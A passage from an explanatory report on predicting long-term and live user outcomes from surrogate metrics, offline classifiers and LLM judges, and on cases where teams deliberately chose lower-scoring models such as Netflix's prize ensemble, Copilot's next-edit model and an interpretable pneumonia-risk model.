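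In simulations based on the same archive, ranking by uncorrected figures put 82% of pairs of candidate proxies in the right order. Subtracting the shared error reduced this to 73%, and the most thorough correction reduced it to 64%. A mild correction that adjusted only for noise in the proxy did best, at 85%. The uncorrected ranking got much of its information about which proxies were good from the shared error. When Provenzano removed that error from the simulated data, the ranking ordered only 60% of pairs correctly, and all but one of the corrections did better.

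Provenzano also ranked the candidates on some of the real experiments and tested the choices on others. The measures ranked in nearly the order the simulation had predicted, although none of the individual differences was statistically significant. The test also showed how easily a company can overstate the benefit of its own method. When data from the same customers were used both to make the decision and to measure its benefit, the apparent benefit of the uncorrected ranking more than doubled.

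Zalando's results do not contradict the Netflix work, which aimed to estimate the relation between effects rather than rank dozens of candidates. The data also differ, since only about 10% of the variation in Zalando's measured north star effects was real, compared with at least 97% in the simulations Bibaut and colleagues ran in 2024. A company with many precise tests should gain from the correction, as should one whose proxies resemble clicks in the clickbait example, where the shared error points the wrong way. Provenzano makes a good case that a company with a few hundred noisy tests should check whether shared error is informative before removing it, but the evidence comes from a single archive.

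### What practitioners have concluded

Companies often do well with a much simpler method than these, the autosurrogate, which is the short-run effect on the target metric itself, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. A team that cares about daily users in six months would look at the effect on daily users this week. The experts at the workshop organised by Sigerson and colleagues broadly agreed that autosurrogates are hard to beat.

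This conflicts less with the GAIN study than it seems to, because the workshop's participants mostly judged surrogates by whether they lead to the same decision as the long-term outcome, which is easier than getting the size of the effect right. In GAIN, the early effect on employment was nearly twice the long-run effect, but a team that used it to decide whether the programme worked would still have reached the right answer.

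Sigerson and colleagues also argue that the high agreement between early and later decisions at Netflix limits how much a more elaborate index could add. But the early decisions Zhang and colleagues studied missed about a third of the later launches, and a better surrogate might find some of those.

Autosurrogates do badly in some situations. Monthly active users has no obvious equivalent in a two-week test, and travel bookings are so infrequent that a company needs earlier signs of interest. Early revenue is a poor predictor of long-term revenue when a company can raise it in ways that reduce engagement. New products and radical redesigns are also difficult cases.

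For teams that do need something more complex, the participants generally preferred a simple surrogate to an elaborate one. Managers want to know why a surrogate rose in a test, and they lose trust in a number that nobody can explain. A simple surrogate also makes it easier to adjust a forecast when the team knows that a test differs from earlier ones.

The participants preferred surrogates learned from experiments to those learned from user records. Few companies have run enough long experiments to do this, because estimating a surrogate's weights from experiments alone takes at least as many experiments as the surrogate has components. User records can still be useful. Two organisations reported that effects on surrogates built from them were highly correlated with effects on the long-term outcome, even if the surrogates did not accurately predict the size of those effects.

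However a company builds its surrogate, it needs at least some long experiments to validate it. Even a few are very valuable because they let the team compare the surrogate's forecasts with what happened, but they may not have enough statistical power to reveal a serious flaw. A surrogate that passes may also work only for changes like those tested. One participant described how a team might find that day-7 engagement predicts day-60 engagement, then start sending a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement would rise, but it would no longer predict day-60 engagement as it had before. Similarly, a surrogate that works for notifications may be very misleading for changes to ranking, so a ranking team needs its own long experiments.

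## Predicting user response to chatbots before launch

Surrogates can shorten an experiment, but a team still has to show each new version to users. Chatbot teams often have more candidate versions than they can test. At Meta, measuring engagement with a version takes seven days, and a typical experiment can compare only a handful of candidates. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Meta could use an offline score to choose which candidates to include in an experiment.

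Predicting user response before launch is harder for chatbots than for rankers. A ranker chooses among films or products that already exist, and logs record how people reacted to many of them, even if exposure bias distorts the record. A new chatbot model writes answers that no user has seen, so teams have no logged reactions to reweight. Instead, they give every candidate model the same set of prompts and score its answers with either a classifier trained on past users' behaviour or another language model acting as a judge.

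### Three links between a score and an experiment

Li and colleagues, who work at Meta, divide the prediction into three links that all have to hold:

- Label to outcome: the behaviour that the classifier learns to predict must represent the result that the experiment measures.
- Scorer to behaviour: the classifier must respond to real differences between candidates' answers, including answers unlike those it was trained on.
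- Test suite to experiment: the choice of prompts, the averaging and the conversion into a forecast must preserve the differences that live users would show.

A team should check the links in this order, because no later adjustment can fix a classifier that has learned to predict the wrong thing.

Meta's label is whether a user starts a new session within six hours of the end of the last one. The classifier, a language model with a yes-or-no output, estimates the chance of such a return from the conversation and the assistant's answer. The live experiment instead measures the change in engagement over seven days among everyone who gets a version. A quick return is also ambiguous, because people may come back whether or not an answer helped, much as Bing's users searched again after poor results.

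The test suite has 4,832 fixed cases from real conversations, each cut off at a user's message. The researchers had a language model read whole conversations and pick out messages where the next answer could change the user's progress, and where a strong and a weak assistant would probably answer differently. A random selection would have wasted many cases on messages, such as greetings, that any model would answer in much the same way.

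Each candidate answers every prompt, and the classifier scores the answers. The raw score is the candidate's average minus the control's average, where the control is the version the candidate is compared with.

Calibration turns this difference into a forecast of the change in engagement. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of four quantities, all known before launch, to the results of past experiments. The four include the raw score and a term for capability tier, which records whether the candidate's model class is higher than, lower than or equal to the control's. They then froze the formula so that later results could not influence it.

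The resulting composite score does not always produce a prediction. The researchers draw test cases at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, recalculate the forecast, and do this 10,000 times. If the middle 95% of the forecasts are all above zero, they predict a rise in engagement, and if they are all below zero, they predict a fall. Otherwise they make no prediction. The 95% range reflects only the chance selection of cases, not the randomness in the models' answers or any error in the calibration, so a prediction does not have a 95% chance of being right.

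### Results in later experiments

Li and colleagues tested the frozen formula on 113 comparisons between a candidate and a control, from eight later experiments. They had computed every forecast before any user saw the candidates. Their main measure was F1, which penalises both mistaken calls and missed effects:

F1 = 2 × correct calls ÷ (calls made + significant live effects)

A call is correct if the experiment finds a significant effect in the predicted direction. The composite made 75 calls, of which 58 were correct, and the experiments found 68 significant effects. The composite's F1 score was 2 × 58 ÷ (75 + 68), or 81.1%.

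| Comparisons | Score | Calls made | Significant live effects | Correct calls | Wrong-direction calls | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 113 | Raw classifier | 72 | 68 | 24 | 31 | 34.3% |
| All 113 | Composite | 75 | 68 | 58 | 0 | 81.1% |
| 78 within a tier | Raw classifier | 40 | 33 | 23 | 0 | 63.0% |
| 78 within a tier | Composite | 42 | 33 | 25 | 0 | 66.7% |
| 35 across tiers | Raw classifier | 32 | 35 | 1 | 31 | 3.0% |
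| 35 across tiers | Composite | 33 | 35 | 33 | 0 | 97.1% |

The raw score and the composite each made 17 predictions where the experiment found no significant effect. They differed mainly in how often they predicted the wrong direction. The raw score did so 31 times, always in comparisons between models from different capability tiers.

The researchers had seen the same failure in the previous batch of 90 comparisons, where the raw score had the wrong sign for all 22 comparisons across tiers. The score had seemed sound in still earlier data, with 57 of 64 such calls correct and only six in the wrong direction. But those six were all among the eight comparisons with the highest raw scores, and the 22 later scores were all far above the usual earlier range. This resembles the extreme-value form of Goodhart's law. Meta masks the tiers in its published data, so outsiders can't tell whether the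 classifier overrated the stronger models or the weaker ones.

The tier term, which corrected the sign, was already in the frozen formula, so the researchers did not add it to repair a failure they had just seen. But it makes the 81.1% weaker evidence for the classifier, because Meta's staff know a model's tier without running any test. With the composite's margins of error, a forecast from the tier alone would have made 22 correct calls and no wrong ones in the batch of 90. The classifier was more useful in an older set of 84 comparisons, where the tier alone had an F1 of 48.2%, the classifier alone 63.9%, and the two together 77.7%.

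### Comparing similar models

Meta uses the composite to decide which checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) to test in experiments and which system prompts (a chatbot's standing instructions) to promote. Both decisions mostly involve versions in the same tier, so the 66.7% figure is a better guide to the method's practical value than 81.1%.

Even the small advantage over the raw score within a tier may be due to chance. When the researchers resampled whole experiments, the gain ranged from 0 to 11.1 percentage points, and they do not consider it established. In the previous batch, only one of 68 comparisons within a tier had a significant live effect. The composite missed that effect and predicted effects in 12 other comparisons.

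The results also depend on a few experiments, because several candidates often share one control. The largest experiment supplied 36 of the 113 comparisons, and the composite's F1 on those was only 51.6%. Weighting the eight experiments equally reduces the composite's overall F1 to 63.0% and the raw score's to 16.0%.

Still, the composite did better than the tools it would replace. Li and colleagues also scored five other offline evaluators used at Meta, a mix of AI judges and rule-based checkers, on 157 comparisons from seven experiments. The composite had an F1 of 72.4% and the raw classifier 55.0%, while the others had 46.7%, 45.8%, 43.9%, 16.7% and 0%. (The figures for the best two are approximate because the researchers had to read their results from screenshots.) Some of these evaluators may have been designed to measure quality rather than engagement, so a low F1 doesn't necessarily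 mean they failed at their purpose, but they were poor predictors of how users would respond.

Longer test conversations may improve the forecasts, since some failures appear only after a user replies. In an exploratory study with a slightly different version of F1, the researchers had a language model play the user. Following 250 conversations for three more turns gave an F1 of 79.8%, compared with 68.2% for scoring one answer in each of 1,000 conversations. Both methods use the same number of classifier scores. However, the researchers chose the best number of turns using the same data. In a broader set of experiments, three extra turns added 6.6 points, with results ranging from a loss of 6.7 to a gain of 23.7.

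Li and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. They decided how to analyse the forecasts, including the split by tier, after the results were in. They did not validate the first two links separately. They studied only candidates that reached an experiment, so they can't say how many good ones the score would have screened out, or whether it works equally well across languages and groups of users. They recommend using the score to decide what to test first, and basing launch decisions on live experiments and human review.

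### AI judges and real users

Training a classifier to predict how users will respond takes a large log of user behaviour. Using a general-purpose language model to judge the chatbot's answers is much easier, but such models have often predicted users' reactions poorly.

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that infers a researcher's interests from a few papers, suggests ways to tailor an answer, and then writes a report. The tool did well in offline tests with simulated users and AI judges. The team then interviewed 21 computer science researchers as they used it, and collected 1,044 judgments of its profiles, suggestions and reports. The interviewees were satisfied in 73% of these judgments. They complained, among other things, that some reports were vague and that some profiles applied a claim from one paper to all of a person's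 work. The offline metrics had missed all nine of the most common faults.

Balepur and colleagues asked four language models to predict how researchers would react to a tool's outputs. Each model received the same context as the researcher, a definition of the fault, and six examples. The researchers liked two thirds of the outputs in the test data, and no model did significantly better than always answering "satisfied" would. The result comes from one tool with a small group of users, and judges trained on many more reactions might succeed. However, these models had much more information about each person than a typical chatbot judge has.

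Judges may also have a consistent taste that differs from users'. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked the answers to each question by votes and divided them into four levels of engagement. Then they asked language models to write answers aimed at each level, and scored all the answers for explicit reasoning, emotional appeal and memorable expression.

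In answers meant to get higher engagement, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Among real answers, votes were more closely associated with emotion and expression, and answers with more explicit reasoning had slightly fewer votes. A formula fitted to predict engagement levels from the models' answers ranked those answers almost perfectly (correlation 0.95), but its correlation with the ranking of real answers was −0.07.

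The detailed comparison used 3,600 real answers, four for each of 900 questions. Four AI judges picked the answer with the most votes between 8% and 16% of the time, worse than the 25% expected from random guessing. A simple model based on the scores for reasoning, emotion and expression picked it 43.5% of the time.

Votes are an imperfect measure of what people like, because they also depend on when an answer appeared, who wrote it and how prominently the site displayed it. In a separate test, 100 people compared AI-written answers with real ones and preferred the AI's in 60.4% of 134 comparisons. The judges' taste may therefore be closer to what people choose when asked to compare two answers than to what they vote for while browsing, which is what a company needs to know to predict behaviour on its site.

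### The base-rate trap

A prediction tool can look accurate without any skill if one result is much more common than the other. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, describes this problem in tools that predict which of two versions of a web page will win an A/B test. Published catalogues mostly contain tests that the changed page won, so a tool that always picks the changed page is right about 75–85% of the time.

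Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells such predictions, which gives it an interest in the answer. It reports mostly negative results, however, and these are more believable for that reason. To correct for the base rate, Dooskin uses Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In one group of 33 tests, the changed page won 31. The judge was wrong all six times it picked the original page, and it missed both tests that the original won. It was right in 25 tests, or 75.8%, while always picking the changed page would have been right in 93.9%. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Given how often the judge picked each page, chance alone would produce 78.0% agreement, so its kappa was (0.758 − 0.780) ÷ (1 − 0.780), or −0.10.

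Across 330 tests, the judge's kappa was 0.14, slightly better than chance. When Dooskin kept only the tests with a statistically significant winner, kappa was 0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.26, so the judge may have done no better than chance. A larger model took 2.8 times as much time and money but did no better.

Even a unanimous panel of judges is weak evidence, because its members tend to make the same mistakes. Two different models agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.74, but each agreed with the real results with a kappa of only about 0.2, probably because they judge web pages by the same criteria. Fifteen experienced human practitioners agreed with one another fairly well (0.53), but with the real results no better than chance (−0.03).

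Abstaining also helped less clearly than it did at Meta. When Squoosh counted only the tests on which the judge's repeated votes mostly agreed, about half of the total, kappa rose to 0.31 for significant results. Kappa was negative in a separate check of unanimous calls on the 33 tests above, but that check was too small to settle the question.

Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that only about 12% of the company's A/B tests end with it shipping a positive result. An LLM judge that rejected every change would therefore agree with about 88% of those decisions but never find an improvement. To be useful, a judge has to agree with a team's decisions more often than it would by always approving or always rejecting changes.

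### Where judges have helped

LLM judges have done better at evaluating recommenders. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation*, Que, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a judge each user's history and asked whether a recommended item matched it. They used two unusual datasets that avoid most exposure bias. In one, 1,400 people reacted to all 3,300 videos, and in the other, 290 shoppers each rated 16 randomly chosen coats.

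The researchers ranked several recommenders by their success on these data, then tried to reproduce that ranking without using the data. For recall over the top 20 videos, the judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the true one, compared with 0.26 for the usual test on stored interactions. For NDCG over the top three coats, the correlations were 0.81 for the judge and −0.76 for the usual test. The judge was less reliable for some longer lists. It also failed when the researchers kept only a tenth of each shopper's history, which amounted to one or two coats.

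*Do LLM-judges Align with Human Relevance in Cranfield-style Recommender Evaluation?* (2025) reports that an LLM judge put about 94% of pairs of recommenders in the same order as human labels did. Longer user histories and fuller descriptions of the items improved agreement. Netflix uses LLM judges to score the short descriptions of its shows. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), higher-scoring descriptions of the same show were associated with more people starting it and fewer abandoning it.

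Information about the user helped the judges in the recommender studies, but it can't fully explain their success, because the judges that failed to predict researchers' satisfaction had it too. The recommender judges also had an easier task. They matched existing items to a user's known history, and their individual mistakes could average out because their judgments were used only to rank whole systems.

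Suppose users like 50% of the items from recommender A and 40% of those from B. A poor judge approves 60% of the items that users like and 50% of those they don't, so it is right only about 55% of the time. It will approve 55% of A's items and 54% of B's, and with 100,000 items from each, that difference is enough to rank A first with confidence. But if the judge is also biased toward B's style, and this adds two points to B's approval rate, B will get 56% and rank first, and more data will only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

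This second kind of error is a greater danger for chatbots than for recommenders. Two recommenders choose from the same catalogue, but two chatbot models may write in noticeably different styles, and a judge may rate one style higher than users do. The raw classifier's failure across tiers was also consistent, so a larger test suite would not have fixed it.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, show when language models' responses can replace people's in an experiment. A team must first calibrate the model's responses against those of real people, and a version of Prentice's condition must then hold, with the model's response as the surrogate. Meta's raw score violated a similar condition, because adding the candidate's tier greatly improved the forecast. The people used for calibration must also be comparable with the people whose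 behaviour the team wants to predict. Averaging several responses from the model reduces random error but does not correct for a failure of either condition.

A more cautious approach is to use simulated people to shrink the live test instead of replacing it. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) combines the model's predictions with results from real users, so that a test needs fewer users. The size of this reduction depends on how closely the predictions correlate with what people do.

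Spotify uses judges to discard weak candidates before an A/B test. It recommends running the same judges on data from the A/B test afterwards to see whether users did better with the version the judges preferred. The A/B test also covers problems the judges were not asked to assess. Spotify's teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to avoid harming secondary metrics, such as crash rates or retention, and no offline evaluation had flagged those problems.

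## When teams choose the model with the lower score

Meta uses its offline score to decide which chatbots to test first, and leaves the launch to live results and human judgement. Other teams have gone further and turned down a model that they knew had the better score. Whether they were right depends on a sum:

net value = value of the score gain − cost of slower answers − cost of building and upkeep − expected cost of rare failures − cost of being less able to inspect the model

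The first term is the gain in the outcome, which a team has to guess if it has measured only the gain in the offline score. Results from Booking.com's 23 pairs of models suggest that this guess may be poor.

### Working out the sum

Booking.com delayed its pages on purpose to measure how slower answers affect conversions. According to the blog summary *150 successful machine learning models*, about 30% more latency (the time a user waits) reduced conversions by about 0.5%. Suppose a new ranker would bring 0.3% more conversions at equal speed, but makes pages 30% slower. Launching the better ranker would then reduce conversions by about 0.2%. If the loss is proportional to the delay, which we can't tell from one measurement, the ranker breaks even at an 18% slowdown.

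Engineers can recover some of the speed. Booking.com runs copies of its models on many machines, computes some answers in advance, handles requests in batches and favours models with fewer parameters. Suppose such work cuts the slowdown from 30% to 6%. The delay now reduces conversions by only 0.1%, so the ranker raises them by 0.2% overall. For a site that earns $100 million a year in commission, that is worth $200,000. If the faster version needs an engineer who costs $250,000 a year, the company still loses money on the model, even though it won its live test.

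A live test with three groups can separate the first two terms. The first group gets pages without the new model. For the second group, the site runs the model but doesn't use its predictions, so any difference from the first group is the effect of the delay. For the third group, the site uses the predictions, so any difference from the second group is the value of the predictions.

The expected cost of rare failures is much harder to estimate. A 1% chance each year of a $10 million failure has an expected cost of $100,000 a year, but a team seldom knows whether the chance is 1% or 0.1%. Being able to inspect a model matters mainly because it helps people find such failures early, so an analysis that lists inspectability and rare failures separately can count the same risk twice.

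### The prize-winning model that Netflix left out

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its members' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Netflix scored entries by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* loosely describes this as the average error, but squaring gives large errors extra weight. If three predictions are perfect and a fourth is off by two stars, the average error is half a star but the RMSE is one star.

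Cinematch had an RMSE of about 0.95. A year into the contest, the leading team had improved on it by 8.43% with a combination of 107 algorithms, which took more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix took only the two best algorithms, according to *Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013), a paper from inside the company. A simple blend of the two had an RMSE of 0.88, about 7.5% better than Cinematch, which was roughly nine tenths of the improvement from all 107. Even these two needed a good deal of work, because their inventors had built them for 100 million ratings, while Netflix had more than five billion, and because they could not adapt as members added new ratings.

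Two years later, the winning entry blended hundreds of models to pass the 10% mark. Netflix tried some of the entry's new methods and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering effort. The drop in typical error from 0.88 to the winning threshold of about 0.857 is roughly a fortieth of a star. People also rate inconsistently, which limits how well any system can predict their ratings. Amatriain notes that this limit was fairly close to the prize threshold.

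By then the score had also become less relevant. Netflix was moving from predicting ratings to choosing and ordering whole pages of videos, based on what members played, browsed and searched for. More accurate rating predictions were therefore becoming less useful, but the winning ensemble would have taken just as much work to deploy. The decision looks right, though outsiders can't check it because Amatriain gives neither the accuracy gain Netflix measured nor an estimate of the work required.

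### A model that has to keep up with typing

GitHub Copilot's next-edit feature predicts the next change a programmer will make nearby in the file. It runs many times a minute, so a correct suggestion that arrives late is of little use. GitHub trained its own small model after finding that larger general-purpose models were accurate but too slow and that the smaller, faster ones made poor suggestions.

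GitHub's first attempt at the model did worse than an ordinary language model. GitHub had trained it on pull requests, which are finished changes that programmers submit for review, and it tended not to edit unfinished code. The engineers then recorded volunteers editing code. A smaller amount of this carefully collected data produced better models than a larger amount of less curated data. The engineers later used larger models to generate training examples for the small one, which gave it some of the larger models' quality without their delay.

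The table gives A/B test results for three updates in 2025, each compared with the model then in use. The last column is the product of the first two changes, assuming acceptance rate means the same here as it does for Copilot's other suggestions.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
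| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

GitHub launched both the May and November models, although a team that judged them by the number of accepted suggestions would have seen no reason to launch the first and would have rejected the second. GitHub had made the May model suggest less often because developers complained of too many suggestions, and it describes the November model's suggestions as better and faster. Suppose the old model showed programmers 100 suggestions and they accepted 30. With the November model, they would see about 75 and accept 29, losing one or two useful suggestions but avoiding about 23 unwanted ones. Most programmers would probably prefer this, although some told GitHub that they wanted a more assertive tool.

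Between those two releases, the company tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer and rejected them all because none was strong enough to replace the May model.

### The asthma rule

In the best-known case of a team giving up accuracy for safety, researchers in the 1990s built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that American hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the project. The researchers chose logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a weighted contribution from each fact about the patient, even though it had an AUC of 0.77 and a neural network had 0.86.

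A third model, made of readable rules, alarmed the team because it had learned from the same data that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. This was true in the records because hospitals knew that patients with asthma were in danger and often sent them straight to intensive care, where they did better than average.

Suppose pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma, while it kills 5% of patients with asthma if they receive intensive care and 20% if they don't. A model trained on records in which asthmatic patients received intensive care will correctly predict a 5% risk for them, and it will score well on an offline test that uses similar records. If a hospital then treats low-risk patients at home, 20% of the asthmatic patients will die. More data from the same hospitals would not reveal the error, because the model accurately predicts deaths under the old policy and the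 hospital is changing that policy.

The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers could have removed asthma from its inputs, but they knew about asthma only because they had happened to see the pattern in another model, and they feared that the network contained other such patterns that nobody would find. A logistic regression can learn a false pattern just as easily, but a doctor can read its weights and object. Google accepts a similar trade-off when it declines to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

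Choosing the logistic regression meant a large loss of accuracy. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the network, with an AUC of 0.86, ranked the two in the wrong order 14% of the time, and the logistic regression did so 23% of the time. Because the hospital used the weaker model, some patients at real risk would have looked safer than they were. The researchers' caution was reasonable, but it rested on judgement, because they knew how much accuracy they would lose and did not know the size of the danger they were avoiding.

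### Updates that break what users have learned

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if programs written for the old version still work with the new one. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to people who have learned when to trust a model. The paper imagines a doctor whose software is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will be readmitted to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor continues to trust its predictions for them.

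They measure compatibility as

compatibility score = cases that both models get right ÷ cases that the old model got right

If all of the new version's errors are new ones, the score in the doctor's case is 93 ÷ 95, or 0.98, which looks excellent. But if elderly patients make up a tenth of the total, the new version is wrong about one in five of them. Like other aggregate metrics, the compatibility score can hide a problem concentrated in one group.

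Online workers played a game designed to test the effect of updates. They decided whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI. They earned 4 cents each time they accepted correct advice and lost 16 cents each time they accepted wrong advice. They could instead pay for a guaranteed correct answer, which left them with no net gain or loss. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting all its advice earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn where the AI failed, for example on blue squares.

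Halfway through, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better if the update introduced no new errors. If it introduced new ones, they earned less than with no update until they had learned the new pattern.

The payoffs explain why. A worker who knows exactly where the old AI fails earns 0.8 × 4, or 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the new AI's errors all fall on objects that the worker trusts it with. Until the worker notices, earnings drop to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16, or 0.2 cents. After the worker relearns the pattern, earnings rise to 0.85 × 4, or 3.4 cents. The update therefore costs the worker 3 cents per object before relearning and adds only 0.2 cents per object afterwards, so each object judged before relearning takes 15 later ones to make up. With 75 objects left, the worker would have to relearn the pattern within about five to break even. A doctor who uses the software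 for years has far longer to recover the loss, provided that the developer does not change it every few months.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how compatible ordinary retraining is. They trained one model on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000, for three prediction tasks and two types of model:

| Task | Type of model | AUC before | AUC after | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
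| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

In the worst case, the replacement got 60% of the old model's correct answers wrong. Good models in regular use should disagree much less than this. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, and if two models are each right 95% of the time, the new one can get at most about 5% of the old one's correct answers wrong.

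To make an update more compatible, the researchers changed the training loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases that the old model got right

With λ = 1, a mistake on one of those cases counts double. As λ increases, the new model gets more of the old one's correct cases right. A developer can make an update somewhat more compatible with almost no loss of AUC, but a highly compatible update loses a good part of the accuracy gain. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tries to ease this trade-off by fitting the update to each user's history. In one test, the best setting for each user improved the trade-off by 12.7% on average, though by under 4% for some users and over 60% for others.

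### Leaving out a dangerous skill

A company may also accept a lower score because the ability being measured is dangerous. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the files that let anyone run and modify the model. Before publishing them, it removed hacking-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning exercises but kept general programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company wanted to avoid releasing open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

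On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of tasks, while a similar model without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%, and that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%.

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19% and kept its score below the best score of a rival open model, which was roughly Moonshot's goal. But without the cuts, the score would have risen 57 points from K3, and the cuts removed less than 10 of those. Breaking into software takes much of the same skill as writing it, so a company that preserves a model's coding ability will also preserve much of its hacking ability.

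The released model remained strong at programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives it 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. We would need the uncut model's score on the same test to tell how much the cuts reduced general ability. The cuts may also make organisations less secure, since, as Moonshot points out, they can use open models to find and repair flaws in their own software.

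The argument for accepting these drawbacks is that a company can't recall open weights. If Netflix had launched the wrong recommender, it could have switched back the next day. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or add a safeguard, so the expected harm from a failure has to include anything people may later do with the model, including retraining it to hack. The possibility of retraining also weakens the protection, because someone with enough data and computing power could restore some of what Moonshot removed.

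### How engineers make the decision

For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers who maintained models for businesses ranging from banking to self-driving cars. Eight said they agreed on a product metric, such as the share of customers who leave, with managers, analysts or customers before the first launch. After that, a change went forward only if it improved that metric. At one company, a new model had to produce a statistically significant rise in subscriptions. Under such a rule, a more accurate model that doesn't increase subscriptions is rejected without anyone having to make a separate decision.

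Ten of the engineers released new models in stages, starting with test machines or a small group of users before moving to larger groups, and personally reviewed the results before each step. Some gave extra weight to particular customers. One company used a model to allocate computing resources, but at the start of the Covid pandemic it had fixed rules that reserved capacity for hospitals, whatever the model recommended.

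Teams also keep weaker models so they can recover quickly when the main one fails. Five engineers had an older or simpler model ready, and one explained that some model always had to be running, even a less profitable one. Other engineers patched a model's output instead of retraining it. When one company's software kept failing to recognise the name of Egypt's president, which has many spellings, an engineer added a rule for that name because relabelling the training data would have taken far too long. Another team's customer-service chatbot sometimes made up opening hours, so the team blocked any suggested reply that contained a time. The filter must also have blocked some correct replies, but a wrong opening time annoys a customer more than a missing suggestion does.

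These patches also need maintenance, and they accumulate over the years. One engineer thought it too risky to remove old filters even after the model had improved, because nobody could be sure what else depended on them. A simple model with forty rules on top may therefore be more complicated overall than the model the team rejected.

The interviews date from 2021 and 2022, before most companies used chatbots, and Shankar and colleagues found many of the engineers through their own professional networks. The researchers recorded what engineers do but did not measure whether it worked. A product metric also protects a company only from the failures it measures. OpenAI has promised to block launches over a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good, in an attempt to prevent other failures.

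### Whether there is anything to give up

In all these cases, the team believed it had to give up some of the score to get something else. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that accuracy and readability don't necessarily conflict. On most data sets, many different models score almost equally well. Statisticians use the term "Rashomon set" for all the models whose loss is within a small margin of the best model's. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to contain a model simple enough to read.

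One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A list of three rules about age, sex and the number of previous offences predicts rearrest about as accurately.

In medicine, Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that had compared logistic regression with more complex methods for predicting patients' outcomes. The complex methods had no advantage on average in the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, and appeared to do better only in those with a high risk. Even the pneumonia dilemma has largely gone away. Caruana and colleagues later used the pneumonia records from the original study to build a model that graphs how each fact about a patient changes the risk. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which is much harder to read. Doctors could see the false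 benefit of asthma in the graph and correct it.

Small differences in score may be due to chance. Suppose two models get 85.0% and 85.3% of the same 10,000 test cases right, and in 5% of the cases only one of them is right. The standard error of the difference is √(0.05 ÷ 10,000), or 0.22 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 0.7. A team that picks the lower-scoring model because it is simpler may lose no accuracy.

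Models with equal scores can still behave differently. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. The classifiers did about equally well on the standard test, but their results varied much more on distorted images. When several models tie, the team can choose among them by testing whatever else it cares about, such as speed, compatibility or performance on unusual cases, without lowering the original score.

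Rudin's argument is strongest where the inputs are few and meaningful, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. It is much weaker for images, sound and language, where nobody has found a short list of rules that competes with a large neural network, and GitHub's small models were worse until the company did a lot of work on them. A large Rashomon set makes it likely that a good simple model exists, but doesn't help anyone find it. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) suggests comparing very different training methods, which tend to reach similar scores where many good models exist. A team can train four or five kinds of model in an afternoon, and if they all score about the same, a search for a readable one is probably worth the effort.

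### When the lower score is a mistake

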